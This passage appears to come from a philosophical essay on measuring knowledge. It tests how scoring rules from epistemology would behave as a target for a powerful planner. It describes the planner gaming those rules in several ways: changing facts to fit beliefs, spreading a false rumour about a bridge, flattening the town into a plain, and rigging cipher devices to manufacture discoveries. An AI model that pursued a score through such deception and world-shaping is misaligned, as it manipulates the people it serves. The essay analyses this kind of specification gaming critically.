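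So a target based on similarity needs weights. Suppose it scores people's picture of the town in two respects, how things work and how long things are, with each match running from 0 to 1. Teaching improves the match on how things work from 0.2 to 0.5, and Trivia improves the match on lengths from 0.1 to 0.9. If the match on how things work gets 90 per cent of the weight, Teaching adds 0.27 to the score and Trivia adds 0.08. With equal weights, Teaching adds 0.15 and Trivia adds 0.40. Teaching adds more only if the match on how things work gets more than about 73 per cent of the weight. Trivia can't score ever higher just by running for longer, because each match is capped at 1 and more measuring adds nothing once people know how long everything is.

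Goodman thought the importance of a property changes "with every shift of context and interest". Treanor admits that this threatens his view, and that the views he criticises face a lesser threat. If every truth is one unit of truth, our interests may affect how valuable someone's knowledge is, but how much she knows is still objective. If the amount of knowledge depends on similarity, and similarity depends on our interests, then even the amount isn't objective. Measuring knowledge by similarity would then be another way of weighting truths by interest, and a tape-measure league could again change how much someone counts as knowing.

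Treanor hopes to avoid this by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone cares about. In a world without people, electrons would still resemble one another in being negatively charged. Things that are either negatively charged or citrus fruits would form a much less natural class. He says this is only an outline of an argument, and concedes that Goodman may be right.

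If Treanor's argument succeeds, the planner can't change the weights by changing people's interests. But the planner may send the father back to the lecture hall, since being afraid of crowds seems a much less natural property than being negatively charged. The weights that best protect his time with his daughter depend on what he cares about, which a planner can change.

### Caring about truth without caring about every truth

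Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, argues that we can value truth for its own sake without valuing all truths equally. The claim that tigers are fierce describes the kind, and it can hold even if some tigers are tame. Likewise, truth as a kind could be valuable for its own sake even if some truths aren't.

Pritchard argues that someone who would rather learn the fundamental nature of the universe than the number of spoons in a kitchen cupboard shows by this preference that she cares about truth. On his view, caring about truth *is* caring about significant truths, so she isn't balancing truth against a separate good of significance. He distinguishes this significance from practical usefulness, which even trivia can have in a pub quiz.

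Pritchard had already said in an earlier paper, which Treanor quotes, that a single proposition can contain a body of information in compressed form. In the 2024 paper he explains significance by a comparison with maps. A rough sketch of a region's main features is a better map of the region than a minutely detailed map of one small area, and trivia is like the detailed map. He adds that there can be several good maps of the same region, such as a political one and a topographical one, and that understanding yourself is just as important as understanding the world. Caring about truth can therefore lead someone to great literature as well as to science. This makes it easier to count the father's knowledge of his daughter as significant than a ranking by natural properties might.

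But Pritchard doesn't say how to score a map, and he accepts that people may disagree about what is important. A hiker and a tax collector would score the same two maps differently. He also describes what a person who already cares about truth would prefer. A planner that only maximises a score has no such preference, so whoever writes the target has to build it into the weights.

### Resemblance can be raised from either side

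Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a target based on resemblance would still be open to world-shaping, that is, raising the score by changing the facts. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait wrongly shows a man without his beard, he can improve the likeness by shaving just as much as the painter can by adding the beard. Similarly, if a town believes its church tower is three metres taller than it is, the planner can make people's picture of the tower match it by correcting their belief or by adding three metres of stone.

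The Simplified world scores even better, because anyone could have a nearly complete picture of the white plain, while no one could have one of the real town. A planner that maximised resemblance would therefore have a strong reason to clear the town away.

This problem arises only when someone uses Treanor's measure as a target. It doesn't count against his account of what it is to know more, since people on the plain might really be less ignorant of their world than we are of ours. Treanor's two devices had to make a copy of an apple, so they worked on the copy. A device instructed only to make the apple and the copy as similar as possible could reshape the apple instead.

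## Changing the world so that existing beliefs become true

A planner with power over a whole town can make people's beliefs true by changing the town. It can change facts to match the beliefs people already hold, or get people to believe things that come true because they believe them. It can also make the town so simple, or arrange events so far in advance, that hardly anything there is hard to know.

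### When it takes less work than teaching

Changing a fact sometimes takes less work than correcting the people who are mistaken about it. If changing the fact takes $F$ hours of work, and correcting each of $n$ mistaken people takes $t$ hours, the planner saves work by changing the fact whenever $F < nt$. Suppose everyone thinks the library opens at nine, when it opens at ten. Asking the librarian to open an hour earlier is enough to make them all right. If a hundred people think the church tower is three metres taller than it is, correcting them is less work, because telling each person the true height takes perhaps a minute, while adding three metres of stone takes weeks. Changing the fact is most likely to save work when many people share the mistake, when they are stubborn about it, or when somebody can change the fact just by deciding to, as with prices and opening hours.

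People's existing beliefs also limit what the planner can do. If sixty people think the tower is 40 metres tall and forty think it is 45, the planner can't make them all right by changing its height. The planner also can't change the past, so it can't make a false belief about when the town was founded true. And some changes make other beliefs false, as when masons alter a tower that people correctly believed nobody had touched for a century.

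Self-fulfilling beliefs take less work, because the planner only has to spread them. If everyone expects Saturday's market to be busy, traders bring more goods and buyers come, so the market is busy. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, retells Selim Berker's example of a patient who will recover from an illness if she believes she will, although 80 per cent of people who have it don't recover. Encouraging her is quicker than teaching her medicine, and probably does her more good. Most facts don't depend on what people believe, but a powerful planner can create that dependence. For example, if it always paints the town hall the colour people expect, every shared expectation about the colour comes true.

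Simplifying the world takes a lot of work at the start but saves work later. In a real town, shops close, neighbours quarrel and roofs leak, so people never finish learning about it. The extreme version replaces the town with an empty white plain. A milder version keeps the town but runs it on a published timetable, so that the bell rings and the bread van arrives exactly on schedule. People can then know what will happen without knowing why.

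### An accuracy score

The rules so far treat each belief as either knowledge or not. Philosophers who study degrees of belief often use a finer score, which compares a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, with the facts. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that it will rain. If it rains, her squared error is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$. If it stays dry, it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The *Brier score* averages these errors over everything she has an opinion about, and a lower score is better.

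If the chance of rain is $p$ and her confidence is $x$, her expected error is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The term $(x-p)^2$ measures how far her confidence is from the chance. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the weather is, and it remains even when her confidence is exactly right. For a fair coin it is 0.25. As long as she can't affect $p$, she does best by matching her confidence $x$ to the chance $p$.

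A planner that can affect $p$ has options besides teaching, which moves $x$ towards $p$. Belief-fixing moves $p$ towards $x$, and a self-fulfilling belief makes $p$ depend on $x$. Simplifying the world pushes $p$ to 0 or 1. For example, if the planner replaces a fair coin with a two-headed one and tells everybody, their expected error falls from 0.25 to zero, but tossing the coin no longer serves any purpose.

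### A leap and a bribe

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published several cases in which a person's beliefs affect how accurate those beliefs are. Konek and Levinstein work through three of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), using squared error to measure inaccuracy.

In the case called Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. If he jumps with confidence $x$ that he will make it, his chance $p$ of making it is also $x$. The term $(x-p)^2$ is therefore zero, and his expected error is $x(1-x)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when his confidence is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1. A planner scored only on accuracy would make Bob certain, but it would have no reason to prefer making him certain that he will get across over making him certain that he will fall, because either belief would turn out true.

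In the other case, Imps, Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in plain view. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. If her confidence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten has a chance of $1-x/2$ of coming out. So if she is certain that the child is there, each has an even chance of coming out, but if she can make herself certain that there is no child on the grass, all ten will come out.

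Suppose Emily matches her confidence about each of the ten to the chance that the child will come out. Her expected total error is then

$$(1-x)^2+10\cdot\frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)=1+3x-\frac{3x^2}{2}$$

With $x=1$ she is right about the child on the grass, but she has an error of 0.25 for each of the other ten, for a total of 2.5. With $x=0$ she has the maximum error of 1 for the child on the grass and no error for the other ten. Denying what is in front of her therefore cuts her total error from 2.5 to 1. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". Measured by squared error, the denial makes her more accurate overall whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Other measures of accuracy would need different numbers, but Konek and Levinstein note that a similar case can be constructed for any of them.

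The counting rule makes the bribe look even better. If Emily believes that there is a child on the grass, she knows one of the eleven truths, because she can only guess about the other ten children. If she denies it, she loses that truth and gains the other ten. If the rule also subtracted points for false beliefs, taking the bribe would lower her score only if the penalty were more than nine points per false belief.

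A planner could make the same trade by more realistic means than mind-reading children. Suppose it falsely convinces everyone in town that the only bridge out is about to collapse. Nobody crosses it. Each person gains one false belief, but can now be sure that all 99 of her neighbours will be in town on Saturday.

### Judging beliefs and judging acts

Greaves thinks anyone who explains rational belief as a means to accuracy must approve of taking the bribe. Konek and Levinstein disagree. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

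The difference is in *direction of fit*, meaning whether the belief should adjust to the fact or the fact to the belief. Konek and Levinstein hold that a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, whereas an act is good to the extent that it makes the world fit what the person wants. Suppose God believes there is light when there is none, and the belief causes light to appear. The belief is then accurate, but it gets no extra credit as a belief for causing the light.

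They therefore judge Emily's state of belief separately from her act of adopting it. Let $c(w)$ be her confidence that $w$ is the actual world, and let $I(q,w)$ be the total error of a set of beliefs $q$ if $w$ is actual. Let $c(w\,\|\,q)$ be her confidence that $w$ *would* be actual if she adopted $q$. The expected errors are

$$\text{state: }\sum_w c(w)\,I(q,w)\qquad\qquad\text{act: }\sum_w c(w\,\|\,q)\,I(q,w)$$

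Suppose Emily believes that the child she sees on the grass is there, and is considering the bribe. The act of taking it would leave her with an error of 1, compared with 2.5 if she refuses. But to judge the bribed beliefs as a state, she compares them with the world as it is now, in which each of the ten other children has only an even chance of coming out. Denying that there is a child on the grass adds an error of 1, and being certain about each of the other ten adds an expected error of 0.5 per child. The total is 6, much worse than the 2.5 for her present beliefs.

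Konek and Levinstein count a person as irrational if she prefers some other state of belief to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. If Emily takes the bribe, she still has conclusive evidence that there is a child on the grass, so she ought to prefer believing that there is one. She is therefore irrational on their view, even though they grant that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. In Leap, they think Bob is rational at any level of confidence, because his confidence always matches his chance of success.

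Sometimes no state passes this test. Konek and Levinstein imagine Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if she is less than 50% confident that he will, and won't otherwise. Whatever her level of confidence, she ought to prefer a different one. They accept that Alice can't be rational here, and attribute this to her situation.

### What each answer costs

Carr thinks that cases like these force a choice. Philosophers had hoped to use the aim of accuracy to justify the usual rules for rational confidence. One of these, *probabilism*, requires confidence to obey the laws of probability, so that someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain is 30 per cent confident that it won't rain. Another, *conditionalization*, is about learning. When you learn $E$, your new confidence in $X$ should equal your old confidence in $X$ given $E$:

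$$C'(X)=\frac{C(X\ \&\ E)}{C(E)}$$

If you were 40 per cent confident that it would be windy, and 20 per cent confident that it would be both windy and wet, learning that it is windy should make you 50 per cent confident that it is wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Greaves and David Wallace proved, for a wide range of accuracy measures, including squared error, that the plans for learning with the best expected accuracy are exactly those that follow the rule in this example. Carr points out that the proof's calculation of expected accuracy leaves out how adopting a belief might change the facts.

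Her main example resembles Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your confidence in succeeding, given that information, was 50 per cent. Conditionalizing would leave you 50 per cent confident, but you can be perfectly accurate only by becoming certain that you will succeed or that you will fail.

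Carr argues that the evidence permits a confidence of 0.5. What the teacher said gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty either way but nothing in between. And you might have good evidence, from experience or even from brain scans, that you are the sort of person who stays unsure in such situations.

The aim of accuracy can also conflict with probabilism. Suppose you will succeed if your confidence that you will is at most 0.5, and fail otherwise. Your most accurate option is to be 50 per cent confident that you will succeed and 0 per cent confident that you won't. Your total squared error is then 0.25. If your two confidence levels had to add up to 1, as the laws of probability require, the lowest possible error would be 0.5. Michael Caie concludes that it is sometimes rational to break those laws.

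We can judge beliefs by how accurate they would be if someone held them. This preserves the idea that rational belief aims at truth, but we have to give up conditionalization and sometimes probabilism. Alternatively, we can keep both rules by ignoring the effects of holding a belief. But then we can't justify the rules by saying they bring us closer to the truth, since anyone who follows them in the handstand case is certain to be less accurate than she could have been. Carr prefers to keep the rules and thinks they need a different justification.

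The error of 6 in Emily's case is the error of the bribed beliefs in a world where Emily doesn't hold them, so neither she nor anyone else would ever have that error. Carr doubts that such numbers describe anybody's beliefs. They seem to her to describe abstract assignments of confidence, and she asks why a believer should care about those.

She also doubts that separating acts from states helps with self-fulfilling beliefs. If you make yourself certain that you will do the handstand, there is nothing wrong with the state you end up in. You could object only to how you got there, but someone aiming at accuracy should take exactly that step. Konek and Levinstein's standard doesn't rule out the certainty either, since it permits every level of confidence in cases like Leap.

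### A planner chooses acts

Konek and Levinstein's reply seems right about Emily as an account of rational belief. It explains why there is something wrong with denying that a child in plain view is there, however many other things she gets right as a result. But it doesn't restrain a planner, because deciding what to do to the town is a choice between acts.

Konek and Levinstein come close to making this point. They see no reason to single out acts of adopting beliefs, because the expected accuracy of any act can be worked out in the same way. Their examples include building the Large Hadron Collider, reading your sister's diary and choosing a breakfast cereal. Failing to build a collider doesn't make anyone irrational as a believer, but someone who cared only about accuracy would decide whether to build one by how much accuracy they expected it to produce. A planner with an accuracy target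 would decide in the same way whether to add three metres of stone, spread a rumour about the bridge or clear the town away.

The planner's own beliefs could be beyond criticism, since it knows that the tower was 37 metres tall and that the bridge is sound. Emily is irrational because she has to deceive herself. The planner deceives other people, and Konek and Levinstein's standard does not rule this out because it applies only to the person who holds the beliefs.

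Konek and Levinstein compare their view to choosing a birthday present. If all that matters is how well the present matches what your partner wants, you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want them. That will probably produce a closer match than paying attention to her and buying what you think she already wants. They reply that paying attention is still the good strategy if the aim is to fit the present to her wishes rather than change her wishes. Most people buying a present already understand this, but a planner instructed to maximise the match will buy the socks and the pill unless a separate rule forbids it.

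### Manufactured discoveries

An instruction to *discover* things might seem safer than an instruction to be right about them, since a planner can't get credit for a discovery by leaving people's beliefs as they are. In 2007 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a system would become curious and creative if it sought observations with patterns it couldn't predict beforehand but could learn quickly. Finding a pattern lets the system compress its records, and the amount of compression measures how much it has discovered.

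Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent with this goal would have little reason to study nature. It could gather resources and build devices that generate secret keys. The devices would encode very regular data, show the agent a long stretch of the result, and then reveal the key. Suppose the data are a million zeros. With a good cipher, the encoded version looks like a million random digits, and the agent can find no shorter way to describe it. Once the agent has the key, it can describe the digits briefly as a million zeros encoded with that key. This counts as an enormous discovery, and the agent can make another as soon as the devices switch to a new key.

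This argument is about a hypothetical agent. An agent that couldn't build such devices would have to look for patterns in whatever it came across, and might behave much as Schmidhuber hoped. Soares does mention a real search that found an unexpected solution. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit, and the algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. The designers hadn't considered those machines part of the problem.

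A designer could try to repair Schmidhuber's goal by giving no credit when a device reveals the key. The devices could then use ciphers that the agent can break with a little effort. Soares expects that, in general, if a designer forbids one route to a high score, the system will take the nearest one still open, because it is still trying to maximise the same thing.

In the town, the planner could post a coded notice every morning and its key at noon. People would solve a real puzzle, but they would learn only what the planner had hidden a few hours earlier. People can't discover a pattern they could already predict, so the planner here makes the world harder to know before making it easier, unlike in the white plain.

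### Scoring Belief-fixing

Belief-fixing makes 1,000 beliefs true for each person. The table compares it with Teaching on several of the rules so far, with a justified belief counted as knowledge as soon as it becomes true. On some accounts of knowledge, people still would not know that the tower is 40 metres tall, because the new stone had nothing to do with why they believe it.

The other assumptions treat the two policies alike where possible. The repaired beliefs cover the same 100 topics as Teaching, people are equally curious about them, and each has a weight of 1, like an ordinary taught fact. For squared error, people are 95 per cent confident of their false beliefs, and Teaching raises their confidence in each truth from 50 to 95 per cent.

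| Rule | Teaching | Belief-fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sorted by topic | 199.8 | 199.8 |
| Nine points off for each false belief | 550 | 10,000 |
| Weighted by curiosity | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted by coverage | 10,900 | 1,000 |
| Hurka's explanatory units | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Reduction in squared error | 247.5 | 900 |

The penalty for error strongly favours Belief-fixing, although it was meant to make the target safer. Making a false belief true changes its score from minus nine to plus one, a gain of ten points. Squared error has a similar effect. A confidently wrong belief has an error of about 0.9 and an undecided one only 0.25, so repairing a mistake improves the score more than teaching somebody something new. Teachers could achieve the same gain by correcting the mistakes, so the planner would compare $F$ with $nt$ for each belief and do whichever took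 less work. The score would not reflect that correcting people is better.

Teaching does better when the weights favour general or explanatory truths, because the planner can raise a tower but can't change a law of motion. The planner can still make some false explanations true, though. If people wrongly think that the north wind dries up the well, the planner could connect a valve to the weathervane so that the wind really does dry it up. From then on, every explanation based on that belief would be correct.

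### Scoring the Simplified world

The white plain has no advantage under the counting rule. People there can note where each block is every ten seconds, but they could collect truths just as fast in the real town with a tape measure. The plain does far better on Hurka's explanatory units, because a rule that explains a million positions scores 2,000,001, just as the rule for the numbered labels did.

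An accuracy target also favours replacing the town with an empty plain. Suppose the target is each person's total squared error on a fixed list of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are trout in the river and whether there is dry rot in the church roof. Someone who is undecided about all of them has a total error of 2,500. Teaching her 1,000 of the answers, to a confidence of 0.95, lowers it by 247.5. Clearing the town lowers it by nearly the full 2,500, because she can see that the river and the church are gone, and so that there are no trout and no dry rot.

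The plain does less well under weighting by curiosity, because few people would stay interested in the blocks for long. They would still be interested in their neighbours, who are much harder to predict than the blocks. If the planner's target includes errors about what people will do next, the planner has the same reason to put the neighbours on a timetable as it had to remove the river.

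## Requiring that the fact explain the belief

In the scoring of Belief-fixing, people counted as knowing the height of the church tower as soon as the masons had finished, although their only evidence was a misprint in an old survey. If such a belief isn't knowledge, defining knowledge properly might be enough to deal with Belief-fixing, without a separate rule about what the planner may do to the town. Philosophers who have worked on the definition discuss single believers, not planners, so the conclusions about the town extend their arguments.

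### A broken thermometer and a hidden helper

*Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) starts from two common thoughts about knowledge, that someone who knows something isn't right merely by luck and that she is right through her own ability to find things out.

To exclude luck, many philosophers require *safety*: the belief could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard as its foremost defenders. A belief can be very probable without being safe. In one of Pritchard's examples, Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. After the draw, she concludes from the odds alone that she has lost. She is right, but she doesn't know that she has lost, because very little would have had to be different for her to win. If she had read the result in a reliable newspaper,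 she would know, even though newspapers misprint results more often than people win lotteries.

Safety also depends on how a person forms the belief. Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that gives random answers, and it happens to show 156. The answer to 12 × 13 couldn't have been different, but Mathema could easily have got a wrong answer by the same method, so Pritchard counts the belief as unsafe.

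In Pritchard's main example, Temp checks the temperature of his room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random within a certain range, but Temp has no reason to suspect this. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading.

Temp's method is perfectly reliable, since every belief he forms this way is true. His beliefs are also safe, because if the thermometer had shown 19 degrees instead of 21, the room would have been at 19 degrees. Yet Pritchard thinks Temp doesn't know the temperature. His beliefs have the wrong direction of fit, because the helper adjusts the room to match the thermometer, when the reading should depend on the room's temperature. Temp's abilities therefore play no part in making his beliefs true.

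Pritchard argues that no improved version of safety would help. Any such condition requires only that belief and fact match across a range of possible situations, and they can match either because the belief follows the fact or because someone changes the fact to fit the belief. Adding safety to the counting rule would therefore reward a planner for making facts fit beliefs more dependably. If the planner would have built the tower to any height the survey gave, nobody who trusted the survey could easily have been wrong about the tower's height.

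### How much credit the believer needs

Pritchard therefore adds an *ability condition*. On his definition, a person knows something if and only if her true belief is safe and is the product of her relevant cognitive abilities, so that being right is significantly to her credit.

Some philosophers go further and require her ability to be the main explanation of why she is right. Pritchard thinks this is too strict. Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The stranger knows the area, and Jenny believes him. Most philosophers would say she now knows the way, although the stranger deserves most of the credit. Pritchard also thinks the stricter condition doesn't exclude enough. Barney looks at a real barn in a district where almost everything that looks like a barn is a façade. His good eyesight is the main explanation of why he is right,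 but he could easily have been wrong, and Pritchard denies that he knows. Pritchard therefore requires ability to be a smaller part of the explanation and relies on safety to exclude Barney.

Pupils are mostly in Jenny's position. A girl who learns at school that the Earth goes round the Sun owes the truth of her belief mainly to her teacher and astronomers. If a target counted only beliefs whose truth is mainly to the believer's credit, Teaching would score very low.

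Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, argues that Pritchard's weaker condition can't separate Temp from Jenny. Pritchard gives Jenny credit because she asked a person rather than a lamp-post, would have avoided an obvious tourist, and would have noticed if the directions were absurd. Kelp replies that we can suppose similar things about Temp. He consulted a thermometer rather than a lamp-post, would have avoided a thermometer labelled out of order, and would have disbelieved a reading of minus twenty. So either both deserve significant credit for these precautions or neither does.

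In Kelp's version, the helper changes the reading to match the room's temperature instead of changing the temperature to match the reading. The reading therefore depends on the temperature, which makes this version a poor test of direction of fit. But Kelp's argument works just as well for Pritchard's version, because Temp takes the same precautions in both.

The same reasoning applies to the townspeople who believed the survey. They relied on a survey rather than an arbitrary source, and they would have rejected a claim that the tower was 4,000 metres tall. If precautions like these are enough to give pupils credit for what their teachers tell them, they seem to be enough to give the townspeople credit once the masons have finished.

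Broncano-Berrocal (2014) makes a more general criticism in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, arguing that the ability condition doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit, even though Pritchard adopted it for that purpose. This seems right for the condition as Pritchard states it in 2012, because how much a person contributes to being right is a separate question from whether the belief adjusts to the fact.

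Carter, in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, takes Pritchard's side about Temp. In Carter's view the helper is wholly responsible for Temp's being right, so Pritchard's theory does deny Temp knowledge. Kelp's list of precautions makes it hard to accept that Temp exercises no ability at all, but one could defend Carter's verdict on the ground that the precautions make no difference to whether Temp is right. A careless Jenny might have followed a tourist's directions to the wrong end of the city, but a careless Temp would still have been right about his room, because the helper matches its temperature to whatever the thermometer shows. Similarly, someone who would have believed any figure in the survey is just as right about the tower as her careful neighbour.

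However, this defence changes the condition from how much credit the believer deserves to whether her ability helps explain why her belief is true. Pritchard (2018) uses wording closer to this, requiring that a person's safe success stand in the appropriate explanatory relationship to her ability. Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard’s anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with Kelp that the theory as it stands should count Temp as knowing. He proposes that Pritchard adopt an extra requirement, which he admits is controversial.

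Kelp's own solution keeps the safety condition and takes the rest from Sosa. An archer's skill includes being able to hit the target in suitable conditions, such as normal winds. If a gale blows a good shot off course and a friend with a wind machine blows it back, the archer hits the target, but the hit doesn't manifest her skill. Similarly, the suitable conditions for reading a thermometer include that it works. Temp's thermometer is broken, so the truth of his belief doesn't manifest his skill. The truth of Jenny's belief does manifest her skill, because her informant is honest and knowledgeable.

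This gives the right results for the town, since a misprinted survey is like a broken thermometer and a competent teacher is like Jenny's informant. But someone has to specify which conditions are suitable, and the planner controls the conditions. If the helper stayed in the room permanently, we might be tempted to count the thermometer and the helper together as a working instrument.

Carter raises a different objection in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. Pritchard holds that a belief can be safe without coming from ability, and can come from ability without being safe. Carter accepts the first claim but rejects Pritchard's argument for the second, which depends on crediting Barney's lucky success to his ability. If Carter is right, Pritchard loses his case for treating safety as a separate condition. This makes little difference to a planner's target, because a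 powerful planner that fixes beliefs makes them safe anyway.

### From fact to belief

In his first Uehiro Lecture, Hurka bases the requirement on direction of fit rather than credit. He treats knowledge and achievement as parallel goods. In achievement, a person's competence should explain her success in changing the world. In knowledge, the explanation should run from the world to the mind, so he wants the fact to help explain the justification. When you see a sheep in a field, the sheep causes the experience that is your evidence. If you see only fresh droppings, a sheep that has since left produced them.

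Hurka thinks philosophers who treat knowledge as a kind of achievement get this backwards. In his version of Temp, where the helper is an angel, he says Temp lacks knowledge because the reading explains the temperature, when the temperature should explain the reading. In another case, a demon wants you to believe that the room is at 20 degrees. The demon would have tampered with a working thermometer if the temperature had been anything else, but it is 20, so he does nothing. Your belief isn't safe, but Hurka thinks you know the temperature because it caused the reading.

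A fact about the future can't explain the evidence you have now, but you can sometimes know it. If you see a farmer leading a sheep towards a field, you can know that the sheep will be there later. Hurka therefore also accepts cases where the fact and the evidence have a common cause. Here, the farmer's leading the sheep explains both your evidence and the sheep's later arrival.

Hurka adds one more condition to handle cases like this one. You see a white, furry animal in a field and conclude that there is a sheep there. The animal is a sheepdog, but a sheep is hidden behind it, and the dog is in the field because it followed the sheep. So the sheep helps explain your evidence, but you don't know that a sheep is there. Hurka thinks this is because you wrongly assume you are looking at a sheep. He suggests that a person's assumptions about how the fact is connected to her evidence must also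 be true and justified. Without some condition like this, any justified true belief would pass, because the Big Bang would count as a common cause of everything.

We can turn these conditions into a scoring rule:

$$S_E=\sum_{i}\sum_{p} J(i,p)\,X(i,p)\,A(i,p)$$

$J(i,p)$ is 1 if person $i$ has a justified true belief that $p$. $X(i,p)$ is 1 if the fact that makes $p$ true, or a cause of that fact, helps explain why she is justified. $A(i,p)$ is 1 if her assumptions about this connection are true and justified. Each is 0 otherwise. The rule is stricter than Hurka's view. He thinks justified true belief has value even without the connection, and he leaves open how much value the connection adds.

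Belief-fixing now scores nothing, because the new stone on the tower doesn't explain why the survey says 40 metres.

But it fails for a slightly different reason from the one Hurka gives for the angel. Suppose the planner builds to match the survey. The misprint then explains both the townspeople's evidence and the extra stone, so it is a common cause, and $X$ is 1. The angel's case has the same structure, since the thermometer reading explains both what Temp sees and how warm the room is. Once we allow common causes, only $A$ excludes these cases. Temp wrongly assumes that the room's temperature controls the thermometer, and the townspeople wrongly assume that a surveyor measured the tower correctly.

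A planner can correct those assumptions. Suppose someone tells Temp about the helper. He reads 21 degrees and concludes that the room is at 21 because the helper made it so. It would be odd to deny that he now knows the temperature. People often learn how warm a room will be from the setting on a thermostat, which controls the room in the same way. So if the planner truthfully announces that it makes the town match the survey, and people have good reason to trust it, they can know the height of the tower. Belief-fixing then earns its full 1,000 points again.

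### New evidence, announcements and plain views

The planner can also keep its alterations secret and supply new evidence afterwards. Once the masons have finished, it commissions a second survey, which correctly reports that the tower is 40 metres tall. The tower's height explains the new figure, people assume that it does, and everyone who reads the survey knows the height.

This takes away some of the advantage of changing facts. Before, changing a fact saved work whenever the cost of doing so, $F$, was less than $nt$, the cost of correcting all $n$ people who were mistaken. If it takes $t'$ to show one person good evidence for what she already believes, changing the fact now saves work only if

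$$F < n(t-t')$$

With the tower, telling people the true height takes no longer than telling them about the new survey, so the planner has no reason to build. But suppose a hundred people firmly believe that the library opens at nine, and it would take half an hour to persuade each of them that it opens at ten. If the planner instead changes the opening time to nine and posts a sign, each person needs only a minute to read it. That saves about 48 hours, less the time it takes to arrange the earlier opening. So the requirement protects a fact much less when people resist being corrected about it.

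A penalty for error weakens the requirement further. If each false belief loses nine points, secretly making one true raises its score from minus nine to zero, even though nobody gains knowledge. A thousand such changes are worth 9,000 points per person, compared with 550 for Teaching. The target could instead deduct nine points for every belief that isn't knowledge, true or false. Secret changes would then earn no points, but the planner would have even more reason to remove people's uncertain beliefs.

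Announcing a change in advance works as well as producing evidence afterwards. Suppose the planner says in March that the tower will be 40 metres tall by September, and then builds it. The planner's decision explains both the announcement and the tower's height, just as the farmer explains both what you see and where the sheep ends up. If the planner has a good record of doing what it says, people know in March how tall the tower will be. This is the right result, because we know in the same way that a library will be shut on Monday when the librarian has decided to shut it and put up a notice.

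If the planner announces that it will *raise* the tower to 40 metres, it reveals that the tower is shorter now, which corrects the original mistake before work starts. To avoid this, the planner could say only how tall the tower will be in September. It could also announce and make pointless changes, such as moving a spoon to a particular drawer at noon. Such changes are no more efficient than tape-measure readings if every truth counts equally, but they become attractive if the target favours truths about the future, because little of the future is otherwise easy to know. The planner would then have reason to run the whole town on a published timetable.

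The Simplified world meets Hurka's conditions without announcements. People on the white plain see a blue block because there is one in front of them, and they correctly assume that this is why they see it. Hurka's conditions concern how a belief depends on a fact, and they place no limit on how the fact came about.

### Promises and money

A rule that refuses credit whenever someone has made a belief true by acting on it would exclude many ordinary beliefs. Suppose Anna promises to return a ladder by Friday. Her neighbour believes her, and she returns it partly because he is counting on it. Similarly, shopkeepers accept banknotes because they expect other people to accept them, and this shared expectation keeps the notes worth having.

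Hurka's conditions handle both cases well. Anna's intention explains both her promise and the return of the ladder. People have long seen shopkeepers take banknotes, which is good evidence that shopkeepers will take them tomorrow, and the habits that explain this evidence also explain what the shopkeepers will do. Under a ban on influence, people would get no credit for knowing these things, and a planner would have no reason to keep its own promises or run a stable currency, which are among its best ways to let people know what to expect.

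A planner that only maximises a score does everything for the sake of the score, from raising the tower to keeping its promises. So although we might want to say that Anna, unlike the planner, acts for her neighbour's sake, we can't define the target by using motives to separate the planner's good influence from its bad influence.

### The town as it would have been

A more careful repair compares the result with the world as it would have been if the planner had done nothing. People get a point for a truth they know only if it would have been true in that untouched world too:

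$$S_0(a)=\sum_{i}\sum_{p} K_a(i,p)\,T_0(p)$$

Here $K_a(i,p)$ is 1 if person $i$ knows $p$, by Hurka's conditions, after the planner has done $a$. $T_0(p)$ is 1 if $p$ would have been true had the planner done nothing. Konek and Levinstein used a similar comparison when they judged Emily's bribed beliefs against the garden as it already was.

The table gives each person's score under three rules. It assumes that people on the white plain note a million positions of the blocks.

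| Policy | Justified true belief | With Hurka's conditions | Also true in the untouched world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Trivia | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Self-reference | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| Belief-fixing, in secret | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief-fixing, then a new survey | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Simplified world | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

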